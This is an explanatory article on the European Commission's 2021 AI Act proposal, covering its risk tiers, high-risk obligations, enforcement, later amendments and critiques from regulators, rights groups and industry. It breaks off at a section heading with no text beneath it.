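# The European Commission's April 2021 Proposal for the EU AI Act

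## What the Commission proposed in April 2021 and why

On 21 April 2021 the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, proposed a single set of rules for artificial intelligence in all 27 member states. The draft was numbered COM(2021) 206 and had the short title "Artificial Intelligence Act". It would ban a handful of uses of AI and allow a larger group of systems onto the market only if they met legal requirements. For some other systems it would require only that people know they were dealing with a machine, and it would leave the rest to voluntary codes.

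The Commission cannot pass such a law by itself. Under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, it writes the first draft, which can then be amended by the European Parliament, whose members are directly elected, and the Council, made up of ministers from the national governments. The draft becomes law only when both agree on the same wording. Parliament decides "on an equal footing with the Council", according to its summary of the file, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). The Commission chose a regulation because it wanted one definition of AI and one list of bans across the Union. A regulation applies directly and in the same words everywhere, whereas a directive sets goals that each country writes into national law.

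### Where the proposal came from

The preparatory work began in 2018, when the Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI with 52 members. The group revised its ethics guidelines after more than 500 submissions, published them in 2019, and then turned them into a checklist that over 350 organisations tried out. The Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, which introduces the legal text, traces the binding requirements for high-risk systems, including those on data, documentation, human oversight and robustness, back to the guidelines.

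The proposal followed political pressure from several sides. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president from December 2019, had promised in her political guidelines to legislate on the human and ethical implications of AI. On 19 February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper setting out policy options for promoting the use of AI and for dealing with the risks of certain uses. The April 2021 proposal took up the second aim. In October 2020 the European Council, which brings together the heads of state and government, asked for a clear determination of which AI applications should count as high-risk. In the same month Parliament adopted resolutions on AI ethics, liability and copyright. The ethics resolution included a complete draft regulation.

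The Commission held a public consultation on the White Paper until 14 June 2020 and received 1,215 contributions. Individuals sent 406 of them, companies and business organisations 352, and academic and research institutions 152. A large majority agreed that the law had gaps or that new legislation was needed, and most respondents explicitly favoured rules graded by risk over blanket regulation. Several warned against duplication and overregulation. Because respondents chose whether to take part, these majorities are weak evidence of what Europeans at large thought. Among those with a view on enforcement, more than half (business associations especially) wanted companies to assess their own high-risk systems in advance and authorities to check afterwards. The Commission adopted that model for most high-risk systems that are not part of an already regulated product. Respondents also mostly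 asked for a narrow, clear and precise definition of AI, but the Commission proposed a broad one.

### The Commission's case

The European Commission's first argument was that national AI rules, which some governments were already considering, would split the single market and leave companies unsure which law applied to them. It therefore based the proposal mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws so that goods and services can move freely. For the limits on police use of biometric identification, it added Article 16, on data protection. The reliance on Article 114 helps explain why a text about fundamental rights looks so much like a product safety law, with checks before sale and a CE mark to show that a product meets EU requirements.

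According to the proposal's first recital, one of the numbered paragraphs in which EU legislators give their reasons, the regulation would also prevent member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless it explicitly allowed them to. Under that wording, a government that wanted stricter rules than the EU's for some low-risk system might have been unable to pass them.

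The other half of the Commission's case was that people who trust AI will use more of it and companies that know the rules will offer more of it, so the single market for AI "will likely flourish". This is plausible, but the Commission had no numbers for it. The table of benefits prepared for its draft impact assessment lists higher trust and legal certainty as "not directly quantifiable", along with higher uptake, and fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights as "not quantifiable". The draft did estimate the costs for each high-risk application, at €6,000 to €7,000 once to meet the requirements, €5,000 to €8,000 in recurring costs, and another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification.

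The Commission put much weight on sparing most of the industry the costs of regulation, because those were the effects it could measure. It proposed burdens only for systems likely to pose high risks to safety or fundamental rights, and it called the resulting requirements the minimum necessary.

### The options and the first, negative opinion

Before it proposes a major law, the Commission compares the alternatives in an impact assessment. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) covered four options, one of them in two versions:

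- Option 1: an EU scheme of voluntary labels.
- Option 2: separate rules for each sector, as the need arose.
- Option 3: one law for all sectors, with mandatory requirements for high-risk AI only.
- Option 3+: the same law, plus voluntary codes of conduct for AI that is not high-risk.
- Option 4: one law with mandatory requirements for all AI, whatever the risk.

The Commission preferred option 3+. It argued that regulating a small number of systems would provide most of the protection, limiting violations of rights and safety while keeping compliance costs, and therefore prices, down. Member states would then have no reason to legislate on their own. By the same logic, option 4 would have imposed costs on harmless software for little gain. The "plus" added little cost, since only companies that chose to join a code would bear it. The Commission also planned separate liability rules to compensate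 people after harm had occurred, and held that only the law and these rules together could fully address the problems it had identified.

The impact assessment nearly held up the proposal. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a body inside the Commission, judges the quality of draft impact assessments. It has no say over policy, but the Commission needs a positive opinion from it (with or without reservations) before putting forward an initiative that comes with such an assessment. The Board gave a negative opinion after a meeting on 16 December 2020 and a positive one later. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) contains both.

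In its first opinion, the Board questioned central parts of the proposal's design. It found that the draft "focusses mainly on the legal form" of the options and did not discuss their precise content. It asked on what basis the Commission had chosen its four prohibited practices, and it wanted a substantiated definition and list of high-risk systems. It also asked how a list that kept changing could give companies legal certainty. It could not tell whether the fixed costs would shut small firms out of the market, or how the proposal would fit with the planned liability rules.

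The Commission resubmitted the assessment on 23 February 2021, and the Board approved it in March, noting substantial improvements. The Board still found that the Commission had neither clearly justified its cost figures nor given their sources, which made it hard to judge the effect on small firms. The Commission published the proposal a month later, although nobody had measured its benefits.

### What counted as AI, and whom the rules would reach

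The rules covered only software that met two tests in Article 3. Its developers had to have used at least one technique listed in Annex I, and the software had to be able to pursue objectives set by humans by generating outputs "such as content, predictions, recommendations, or decisions" that influence the environment it interacts with.

Annex I listed machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from data; logic- and knowledge-based approaches such as expert systems, where people write the rules by hand; and statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods. A credit-scoring formula that a bank's analysts had fitted with ordinary statistics could pass both tests without any machine learning in it. The list was deliberately broad. Salvatore Scalzo, presenting the text for the Commission, said the aim was to cover all AI, including traditional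 symbolic systems and techniques not yet known. The Commission would be able to amend the list to keep up with new techniques, unless Parliament or the Council objected within three months.

The wording is based on a definition that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019. The Commission made two substantive changes. It added "content" to the outputs, and it put the OECD's statement that AI systems operate with varying levels of autonomy in a recital instead of the article. Without autonomy as a criterion, little in Article 3 distinguished AI from older software, which became one of the main objections to the definition.

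The rules would mainly bind providers and users of AI systems. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The proposal uses "user" to mean the organisation that operates the system, so an employer that runs recruitment software is a user, but the job applicant is not. The term excludes individuals who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

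Under the proposal, providers had to comply wherever they were based if they sold their systems or put them into service in the EU. The proposal also covered providers and users outside the EU whenever their system's output was used in the Union. The Commission wanted to stop European companies from avoiding the rules by sending data to a contractor abroad, who would run a high-risk system there and send back only the result. Denmark supported this aim but found it unclear how anyone could enforce the rule in practice, according to its comments in the Council of the European Union's working paper *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021).

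The proposal excluded AI developed or used exclusively for military purposes. It also excluded foreign public authorities and international organisations that used AI under law-enforcement agreements with the EU or its member states.

### The levels of risk

The Commission proposed banning the uses in the top tier, which it considered incompatible with EU values. One example is social scoring, in which a public authority rates people's trustworthiness over time from their social behaviour and then treats them worse in an unrelated part of life.

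The next tier below the banned practices was high-risk systems. Providers could sell these only after meeting the requirements of Title III of the proposal and completing a conformity assessment, a check before sale that the system complies. Software that scores exams was high-risk, for example, because it can decide a person's access to education and a career. The proposal classified a system as high-risk based on its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. This approach followed existing product safety law, and it left no obvious place for AI with many possible uses.

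The proposal required only disclosure for the next group, which included chatbots. It added no duties for the last group, which included spam filters and, according to the European Parliament, the vast majority of AI systems.

The Commission's own documents differ on whether this makes three levels or four. The memorandum distinguished unacceptable risk, high risk, and "low or minimal risk". The Commission's publicity page, *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), listed four levels, with "limited risk" as a separate level for systems subject to disclosure duties. Outside summaries differed in the same way. The Library of Congress' *European Union* (2021) put disclosure and voluntary compliance together under low risk, while eucrim's *Commission Proposes Artificial Intelligence Act* listed four levels.

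The three-level count is closer to the legal text than the familiar four-step pyramid. Article 52, which contains the disclosure duties, contains no "limited risk" class. Its last paragraph leaves the high-risk rules in place, so one system could fall under both, an overlap the pyramid does not show. For example, a police force that used AI to read a suspect's emotional state would be operating a high-risk system and would also have to tell the suspect about it.

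National authorities could act against any AI system that endangered health, safety or fundamental rights, even one that complied with every rule, and could order its withdrawal. The lowest risk level was therefore not entirely outside the law, although eucrim described it that way.

### Disclosure duties and voluntary codes

Article 52 covered three situations, and the duty did not always fall on the same party.

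Providers had to design chatbots and other systems that interact with people so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious from the context. Systems that the law authorises for detecting and prosecuting crime were exempt, unless the public uses them to report an offence.

The user of an emotion recognition or biometric categorisation system had the duty to inform the people exposed to it. (Biometric categorisation sorts people by traits such as age, sex or ethnic origin, using their bodily data.) A shop that ran such a system on its customers, for example, would have to tell them. For these two kinds of system, the exemption for crime detection applied only to categorisation.

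The proposal also required users to disclose deepfakes, meaning images, audio or video that AI has generated or altered and that a person would wrongly take for authentic. Users were exempt if the law authorised the use for fighting crime, or if the use was necessary for exercising free expression or artistic and scientific freedom. The rule did not cover machine-written text. It also did not cover private people who made deepfakes for amusement, because they did not count as "users".

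Article 69 required the Commission and the member states to encourage voluntary codes of conduct for AI systems that were not high-risk. Providers could write a code, individually or through their associations, that committed them to some or all of the requirements for high-risk systems, or to other goals such as environmental sustainability and access for people with disabilities.

### Enforcement and fines

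Member states would enforce the rules. Each would name one or more competent authorities, which could be existing bodies, and make one of them the national supervisory authority. The authorities would need expertise in AI, fundamental rights and product safety, and the Commission estimated that this would take between 1 and 25 extra full-time posts per country. They could demand full access to a provider's training and testing data and, where necessary to check a high-risk system, its source code. They could also order a provider to correct, withdraw or recall a system. If one country took a system off its market and another objected, the Commission would decide whether the measure was justified.

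At EU level, the Commission proposed a European Artificial Intelligence Board, made up of the heads of the national supervisory authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions. The Board could issue opinions and recommendations and share good practice, but it could not investigate or fine companies. The Commission would chair the Board, convene its meetings, prepare its agenda and have to consent to its rules of procedure, so the Board would have little independence from the body it was meant to advise.

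Article 71 set the maximum fines, and Article 72 set much lower ones for EU institutions:

| Infringement | Maximum fine | Maximum for EU institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Using a banned practice, or breaking the data-quality rules for high-risk systems (Article 10) | €30 million or 6% of worldwide annual turnover | €500,000 |
| Breaking any other requirement or obligation, including disclosure | €20 million or 4% | €250,000 |
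| Giving authorities or certifiers incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | €10 million or 2% | none specified |

For companies, the maximum fine was the higher of the fixed sum and the percentage of turnover. In every band, the percentage gave the higher amount once turnover passed €500 million, so a company with €10 billion in sales risked a fine of up to €600 million for a banned practice. The fixed sum could exceed a start-up's entire revenue, although member states had to take the economic viability of small providers into account. The Commission took data seriously enough to put poor training data in the same top band as prohibited systems. Each member state would decide whether, and how much, its own public authorities could be fined, even though many systems on the high-risk list were for police, border guards and welfare offices.

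The proposed regulation was to apply two years after it entered into force, except that the rules on fines would apply after one year and the rules on the Board and national authorities after three months. High-risk systems already in service by the two-year date would be covered only if their design or purpose later changed significantly. Parliament and the Council then spent three years amending the text. Parliament approved the 2024 Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, on 13 March 2024, and the Council approved it on 21 May. They signed it on 13 June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024.

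## What providers of high-risk AI systems would have had to do

Title III, the longest part of the proposal, contained the rules for high-risk systems. Suppose a small software firm sells a program that reads job applications and ranks the candidates, and an employer buys it to decide whom to interview. Under the proposal, the firm is the provider and the employer is the user.

### Two ways into the high-risk class

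Article 6(1) classed some AI systems as high-risk based on existing product safety law. The system had to be a safety component of a product, or a product itself, covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex II, such as those on machinery, medical devices and toys. That law also had to require an outside body to check the product before sale, so AI in products that manufacturers could certify themselves was not high-risk under this rule. Cars and aircraft have their own approval rules, so the proposal did not apply to them directly. The Commission would only have to take the new requirements into account when it next wrote rules for those sectors.

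Other systems were high-risk because Annex III listed their use. The list covered eight areas:

- remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database
- critical infrastructure, such as safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity
- education, including admissions and the scoring of tests
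- employment, from recruitment to promotion, dismissal and the monitoring of staff
- essential services, including credit scoring, public benefits and the dispatch of emergency services
- law enforcement, including polygraphs and predictions that a person will offend
- migration, asylum and border control, including the examination of visa and asylum applications
- justice and democratic processes, including tools that help judges research and apply the law

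The ranking software belongs to the employment area. The European Commission included hiring because such systems can shape people's careers and livelihoods and perpetuate old patterns of discrimination, for example against women or people with disabilities. A listed use would still have had to be lawful under other EU or national law. For example, a police force would have needed permission under those laws to use an AI polygraph, even if the system complied with the proposal.

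Article 7 allowed the Commission to add a use to the high-risk list without a new law if the use fell within one of the eight listed areas and posed a risk at least as great as the uses already there. The Commission had to weigh, among other things, any documented harm, whether people could realistically opt out, how much power the system's user had over them, and how reversible the outcome was. The article gave it no power to remove a use. Adding a use outside the eight areas would have required Parliament and the Council to amend the regulation.

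### What the firm had to build and document

Article 9 would have required the firm to run a risk management process for as long as the product was in use. The firm had to identify the known and foreseeable risks and estimate them for both the intended purpose and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". An employer might misuse ranking software, for example, by rejecting everyone below the top twenty without opening their applications. The firm had to revise its estimates with data collected after sale. It also had to design risks out as far as possible, control those it could not remove, and tell users about the rest. Before sale, it had to test the software against metrics and thresholds it had set in advance. Any remaining risk had to be "judged acceptable". Article 9 did not specify who would judge this, but it would have been the firm, since no outsider would examine this product before sale.

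Article 10, on data, looked much stricter. It required training, validation and testing data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Taken literally, this was probably impossible for the firm. Ranking software may well learn from past hiring decisions, and employers rarely find out how the people they rejected would have done the job, so the data would be incomplete however careful the firm was. If those employers preferred men, the software may also learn to prefer men, even from accurate data. The proposal dealt with this problem separately, by requiring providers to examine their data for possible biases. Where strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, they could even process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, subject to safeguards.

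The European Commission set a lower standard in recital 44 than in Article 10, where the recital required data only to be "sufficiently relevant, representative and free of errors and complete" for the system's intended purpose. On that reading, the firm needed data good enough for ranking applicants in the countries and occupations it served. This reading is more sensible, and Article 8 supports it by making the intended purpose relevant to every requirement. But a recital can help interpret an article but cannot change it, and a breach of Article 10 carried the highest fines, so a cautious provider would have had to worry about the literal text. The Council's presidency began to soften the article's wording in January 2022, and the 2024 Act requires data to be free of errors and complete only "to the best extent possible".

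The firm also had to write technical documentation detailed enough for an authority to judge whether the system complied. Annex IV set the minimum contents, which included the general logic of the algorithm, what it was designed to optimise for, where the data came from and how it was labelled, any pre-trained systems from other companies, and test reports dated and signed by the responsible staff. The documentation also had to state how accurate the system was for specific groups of people. The firm had to keep the documentation available for ten years after putting the system on the market. Article 12 also required the system to keep logs automatically, so that its actions could be traced later.

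Employers would not normally see the technical file, but they would get the instructions for use. Under Article 13, these had to state the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that could make it less accurate or create risks, and its performance on the groups it was meant to be used on. If the program ranked older applicants less reliably, for example, the provider would have had to say so in the instructions.

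Article 15 required an "appropriate level" of accuracy but did not specify a number. The system also had to withstand errors and attempts at manipulation. A crude example of manipulation is an applicant hiding keywords in white text to climb the ranking. If the program kept learning after sale, the firm had to guard against feedback loops, in which the program's own biased rankings become its new training data.

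### Human oversight

Article 14 would have required providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people could oversee them effectively. Providers could build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the organization using it to carry out, or do both. As appropriate to the circumstances, these measures had to enable the people overseeing the system to "fully understand" its capacities and limitations, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its recommendations, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. For example, hiring software might show a recruiter why a candidate ranks low and let the recruiter reorder the list.

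None of this obliged the recruiter to look at any particular application. The proposal was stricter about remote biometric identification, requiring at least two people to confirm a match before the user acted on it. For other high-risk systems, it regulated how they were designed more closely than how people used them.

Recital 48, on oversight, also differed from the articles, but this time the recital was stronger. It said the measures should, where appropriate, guarantee that the people assigned to oversight have the "necessary competence, training and authority". Article 14 did not repeat this condition, and Article 29 left employers free to organise their own resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures. Much therefore depended on the provider's instructions, and a firm that wants to sell software has little reason to make them demanding. The 2024 Act made the condition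 binding and placed the duty on the organisation that uses the system.

### From self-check to monitoring after sale

Article 17 would have required providers to have a quality management system that set out in writing their procedures for design, testing, data handling and incident reporting, and the responsibilities of management and staff. A small firm could have scaled its system to its size.

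The firm would then have had to carry out the conformity assessment. For recruitment software, Article 43 prescribed "internal control", a procedure set out in Annex VI. The firm would verify that its quality management system met Article 17, examine its technical documentation against the requirements, and check that the design process and the plan for monitoring after sale matched that documentation. It would not have had to send the documentation to anyone unless an authority asked for it.

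After concluding that its system complied, the firm would have signed an EU declaration of conformity, which would have made it legally responsible for compliance, and put the CE mark on the product or its documents. The mark would have allowed it to sell the software in every member state. The firm would also have had to enter the system in a public EU database, with its intended purpose, the countries where it was available, the declaration and the instructions for use. Because the database would not have listed the employers, an applicant could have learned from it that the product existed, but not whether a particular company was using it.

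The obligations continued after sale. The firm had to collect data on how the software performed, correct or withdraw it if it no longer complied, and report serious incidents to the authorities. It also had to report malfunctions that breached EU law protecting fundamental rights, which could include discrimination against applicants. Both kinds of report were due within 15 days of the firm becoming aware of the problem. A substantial modification required a new conformity assessment, but changes that a learning system made by itself did not, provided that the firm had planned for them and documented them in the original assessment.

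### What the employer had to do

The employer had far fewer duties. Under Article 29, it had to follow the firm's instructions, keep the logs it controlled, and make sure any input data it controlled were relevant to the system's purpose. It also had to monitor the software in use. If it noticed a serious incident or had reason to suspect a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it had to stop using the software and tell the firm or the distributor. It had to use the firm's instructions in any impact assessment required by data protection law. Article 29 did not require it to tell applicants that software had ranked them.

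An employer could unintentionally take on all of a provider's obligations. Article 28 treated a user as the provider if it put its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modified it or changed its intended purpose. For example, an employer that used the applicant-ranking system to choose which existing staff to dismiss would have had to produce the documentation and conformity assessment for that new purpose, and the original firm would no longer have counted as the provider.

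### Why the firm checked itself

Most systems in Annex III followed the same procedure as the ranking software. The possible checks before sale were:

| System | Who carried out the check |
|---|---|
| Uses in the other seven areas of Annex III, including recruitment | The provider |
| Remote biometric identification, with harmonised standards or Commission specifications fully applied | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chose |
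| Remote biometric identification, with no such standards or specifications, or only partly applied | A notified body |
| AI in products under existing safety law | Whoever that law required, usually a notified body |

A notified body is an independent organisation, usually a private certifier, that a member state has approved for such checks. If the biometric system was for the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or an EU institution, a public supervisory authority would have done the checks instead.

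An outside assessment by a notified body would have been far more thorough than an internal one. The notified body would have had full access to the training and testing data and, where necessary, the source code. It could have demanded more tests or run its own, and it would have had to audit the provider periodically. Its certificates would have been valid for at most five years.

In recital 64, the European Commission considered it appropriate to limit outside checks of stand-alone AI systems, "at least in an initial phase", because professional certifiers had more experience with product safety and stand-alone AI posed different kinds of risk. It also called for a notified body for remote biometric identification, but did not mention there that Article 43 let providers avoid this requirement by applying the standards.

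The argument about experience has some merit, because in 2021 few certifiers could have judged whether a hiring algorithm was fair, and a badly done certificate might have reassured employers without protecting anyone. But certifiers learn by certifying, and the proposal gave them almost no stand-alone AI to practise on. Article 43(6) would have let the Commission require outside checks for the other seven areas later, after considering how well self-assessment was working and whether notified bodies had the capacity. The Commission would have had to judge how well self-assessment was working largely from incidents and inspections, because firms kept their assessments in their own files.

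### Who would decide what was good enough

The ranking firm would not have found in Title III what level of accuracy was "appropriate" or when a remaining risk was "acceptable". The Commission expected harmonised standards to supply these details. A European standards body writes these technical standards at the Commission's request. A provider that followed them would be presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. It could use another method, but would then have had to show that the method was sufficient. The Commission could write "common specifications" where standards were missing or inadequate.

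*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, by the legal scholars Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), objects that this would pass the real rule-making to private standards bodies. It traces much of the proposal's wording to a 2008 decision that serves as a template for EU product safety laws. That template works tolerably well for deciding how much load a lift cable must bear. It is harder to defend for deciding how large a gap a hiring program may produce between its rankings of men and women, because choosing a figure or a method is a decision about discrimination as much as engineering.

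The objection slightly overstates how much the standards would have settled. The standards were voluntary, anti-discrimination law would still have applied, and an authority could have acted against a dangerous system even if it complied. But a small firm would have found it hard to give up the presumption of conformity, because it would then have had to interpret the requirements itself and defend that interpretation to an inspector. On the points that mattered most to applicants, the standards would probably have been the rules that firms followed in practice.

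### The standards came late

The 2024 Act kept the main features of this design. The European Commission's *AI Act* page still lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of high-risk AI, and providers of such software still assess their own compliance. The plan therefore continued to depend on standards, which were expected in 2024 or 2025. CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies responsible for the standards, missed the Commission's deadline of April 2025, so companies faced obligations from August 2026 without the standards that were supposed to explain how to meet them.

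On 19 November 2025 the Commission published a package of changes to EU digital law, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The part on AI became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission wanted to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. Parliament and the Council replaced this link with fixed delays, according to A&O Shearman's briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

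Parliament gave its final approval in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) press release, the postponement was meant to prevent legal uncertainty. The Council followed on 29 June, and the regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. It moved the start date for the uses in Annex III, including employment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review (2026) reported. The start date for high-risk AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

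The amending law also stopped the 2024 Act from applying directly to machinery. The Commission can instead add AI requirements under the machinery regulation, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). For other products, such as medical devices and toys, the Commission can limit the 2024 Act's application where the sector's own law has similar AI requirements.

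Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who considers the high-risk requirements excessive, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and wrote that Brussels had only gained time. That fairly describes the delay, which left the ranking firm's basic obligations in place. With fixed dates, the firm at least knows when it must be ready, but the dates no longer depend on the standards. If the standards are late again, the firm will have to comply in December 2027 without them.

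## The objections: bans too narrow, burdens too heavy

Article 5 of the proposal banned four practices, which carried the highest fines. Data protection authorities and rights groups objected that the bans were too narrow to stop much. Business groups objected that the rest of the text would burden far more software than necessary.

### The four bans

The banned practices were:

- subliminal manipulation, meaning AI that works on people below the level of their awareness in order to change their behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, physical or psychological harm
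- exploiting a group's vulnerability due to age or disability, for the same purpose and with the same kind of harm
- social scoring by or for public authorities, if it leads to treatment that is disproportionate or unrelated to the setting the data came from
- live remote biometric identification by the police in places open to the public

The last ban had three exceptions. Police could search for specific victims of crime, such as missing children. They could act against an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack. They could also look for people suspected of any of the 32 kinds of offence on the European arrest warrant list, if the maximum sentence was at least three years. That list includes non-violent offences such as fraud and product piracy.

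A judge or an independent administrative authority had to approve each use in advance as necessary and proportionate. In urgent cases, the police could start without approval and request it during or after the operation. Police could use the systems only if their country had passed a law allowing it, which no country was required to do. The ban also covered only use, while the other three bans covered sale as well, so companies could have gone on selling live recognition systems under the high-risk rules.

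### What the bans missed

In briefings, Commission officials gave an example of each kind of manipulation. In one, an inaudible sound in the cab pushes truck drivers to drive longer than is safe, and AI finds the most effective frequency. In the other, a talking doll encourages a child to do increasingly dangerous things as a game. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius write that these examples "border on the fantastical" and doubt the bans would have much practical effect.

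Both bans on manipulation were too narrow partly because they required intent, which few companies would admit to. Sellers of stalkerware, software for spying on someone's phone, already market it as a way to keep track of children. A company could also have sold a general tool and left its customer to configure it for manipulation.

The ban was also narrow because it required physical or psychological harm. A video feed that keeps a teenager awake every night may do damage over a year even if no single night is harmful enough to prove a breach. Financial loss did not count, so a system that talked elderly people out of their savings would have escaped the ban unless someone could also show one of the required harms.

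The European Commission had already said in its memorandum that existing laws on data protection, consumer protection and digital services could cover other manipulation of adults. This is partly right, because a 2005 directive bans business practices that materially distort consumers' economic behaviour, even without physical or psychological harm, and so could cover the savings case. But the directive protects people only as consumers, so it would not cover a system designed to discourage people from voting, and the proposal's ban probably would not have either.

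The ban on social scoring left out private companies. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius saw no clear reason for this, since exclusion by a delivery, telecoms or transport company can harm a person as much as losing a public service. The ban's limits were unclear even within government. The Commission gave the example of a banned system that flags children as at risk because their parents divorced or missed a doctor's appointment. But a welfare office might have argued that credit card records and benefit claims belong to the same "context" because both concern money.

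### The data protection bodies and facial recognition

On 18 June 2021 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) called for a general ban on automated recognition of people in public places. The ban would apply to all users and cover recognition by face, gait, voice or any other trait. In their *Joint Opinion 5/2021*, they warned that the limits on the Article 5 bans could make them "meaningless in practice".

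The two bodies objected to each limit on the police ban. The ban covered only live identification, but police who search recordings after a protest can deter people from attending the next one just as effectively. It also covered only the police, although private security firms using the same cameras are just as intrusive. The two bodies expected the exceptions to make the ban ineffective, because there would almost always be enough suspects at large to justify leaving the system on. Their leaders said that such systems in public places meant "the end of anonymity in those places", Computer Weekly reported.

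They wanted several other bans too:

- all social scoring, including by companies
- systems that use biometric data to sort people by ethnicity, gender, or political or sexual orientation
- emotion recognition, except for purposes such as health and research
- police predictions of whether a particular person will offend

They also wanted outside checks for high-risk systems generally, and they wanted data protection authorities to be the national supervisors. The last request would have enlarged their own role, but they had a practical argument for it, since these authorities already enforced the law on AI that processes personal data.

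The European Commission said it singled out live identification for the ban because its effects are immediate and there is limited chance to check or correct a result. Searching recordings and identification by private firms were not banned, but both were classed as high-risk and subject to data protection law. The Commission's reasoning addresses mistaken matches but not the objection about protests, where critics fear that the system will identify people correctly.

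EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, and its allies were already campaigning against biometric mass surveillance before the proposal appeared. In February 2021 their campaign, Reclaim Your Face, began collecting signatures for a European Citizens' Initiative against the practice. A million signatures would have obliged the Commission to respond, but the campaign fell far short.

### No rights for the people affected

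The proposal gave job applicants no right to complain if ranking software wrongly placed them last. The EDPB and EDPS called the text's omission of people affected by AI systems a "blind spot" and urged legislators to specify their rights and remedies.

On 30 November 2021, a group of organisations published a joint statement, *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021). It counts 114 signatories, while EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021) counts EDRi and 119 others. The drafters included Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and the European Disability Forum. They wanted people affected by AI to be able to complain to a national authority and obtain a remedy. CADE's *Civil society groups urge EU to prioritise fundamental rights in AI regulation* reports that they also wanted wider bans and a duty on users of high-risk systems to assess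 the impact on human rights.

*Civil Society Organisations Call for Prioritisation of Fundamental Rights in AIA* (Pingen, 2022) reports that the signatories called the proposal's approach to risk "dysfunctional". Part of the problem is that a provider assesses a system before knowing where it will be used. Software that predicts which pupils need help may be useful in one school but used to exclude those pupils in another. The data protection bodies made a similar point and wanted users to carry out their own, more specific assessments.

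The European Commission expected its rules on transparency and traceability, and strong checks after sale, to make redress possible. Equality bodies, for example, could have obtained a provider's documentation when their work required it. That would have helped an applicant who already suspected discrimination and found an authority willing to investigate. But the applicant would have had no right to see the documents and might never have learned that software was involved.

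### Could governments have filled the gaps?

Critics also feared that the first recital, which barred national restrictions, would prevent governments from filling gaps in the proposal. The definition of AI covered much ordinary software, but the proposal offered only voluntary codes for most of it. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that the EU regulation might therefore displace legitimate national policy. A country might, for instance, have been unable to require supermarkets to explain their pricing software.

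This gave rights groups their own reason to worry about the definition of AI that industry disliked, because counting more software as AI left less software that governments could safely regulate.

The European Commission maintained that the proposal left room for national action that did not undermine its aims. But neither of its two examples, organising market surveillance and fostering innovation, would let a government restrict a product. It is uncertain how far the proposal would have pre-empted national law, because the courts would have had to interpret the articles as well as the recital. The 2024 Act kept the recital's wording but lets member states adopt rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers.

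### The industry case

*An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (Glauner, 2021) argued that the regulation was unnecessary and would do harm. Glauner, who teaches AI at the Deggendorf Institute of Technology in Bavaria and advises companies on it, gave this evidence on 6 May 2021 to a joint meeting of the EU affairs committees of the German and French parliaments.

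Glauner said that because the proposal's definition of AI included "statistical approaches", any program that calculates an average would count as AI, and every company that used software would face unforeseeable risks. The claim about companies goes too far, since most software would have had no new duties even if it counted as AI. But the objection is reasonable for the eight high-risk areas. For example, a college might use a small program that averages applicants' marks and admits those with the highest scores. Read literally, the proposal would have required risk management, technical documentation and a conformity assessment for this program, even though anyone could check its results by hand.

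Industry also complained that the proposal duplicated existing law. Product and sector laws already covered many dangerous uses, and Glauner wanted new rules only where those laws left a gap. Two German trade associations had taken similar positions before the proposal. The German AI Association preferred to adapt existing rules for particular uses, and Bitkom, which represents digital companies, thought even a general law on "algorithmic systems" unworkable. Glauner also warned of contradictory requirements in automated lending.

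The European Commission had tried to prevent duplicated paperwork. Its proposal would have let a medical device maker use one set of technical documents and one assessment for both the AI Act and medical device law. Banks could have built the AI risk checks into their existing procedures, with financial supervisors enforcing the rules. This would have reduced the paperwork, but manufacturers would still have had to meet two sets of requirements.

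Some requirements also looked impossible to meet, most plainly the demand for complete and error-free data. Glauner focused on documentation, registration and incident reporting, and compared these requirements to those for nuclear power plants and aircraft. The comparison is hard to accept for most systems on the high-risk list, because their providers would have checked their own products. Glauner predicted that safety-critical AI, for example in healthcare, would become almost impossible to develop or use in the EU, but gave no example of a product that would have had to be withdrawn.

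The argument about small firms was better. Glauner said that the EU's data protection law had strengthened the large American cloud companies it was meant to restrain, because they could afford lawyers and fines. He expected the AI rules to do the same. Foreign companies would have had to follow the same rules in the EU, but a large company can spread the fixed cost of compliance over more sales. The Commission offered small firms lower assessment fees and "regulatory sandboxes", where they could test products under an authority's supervision. Glauner objected that firms in a sandbox would have to share their data and AI with the authorities.

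### The dispute over costs

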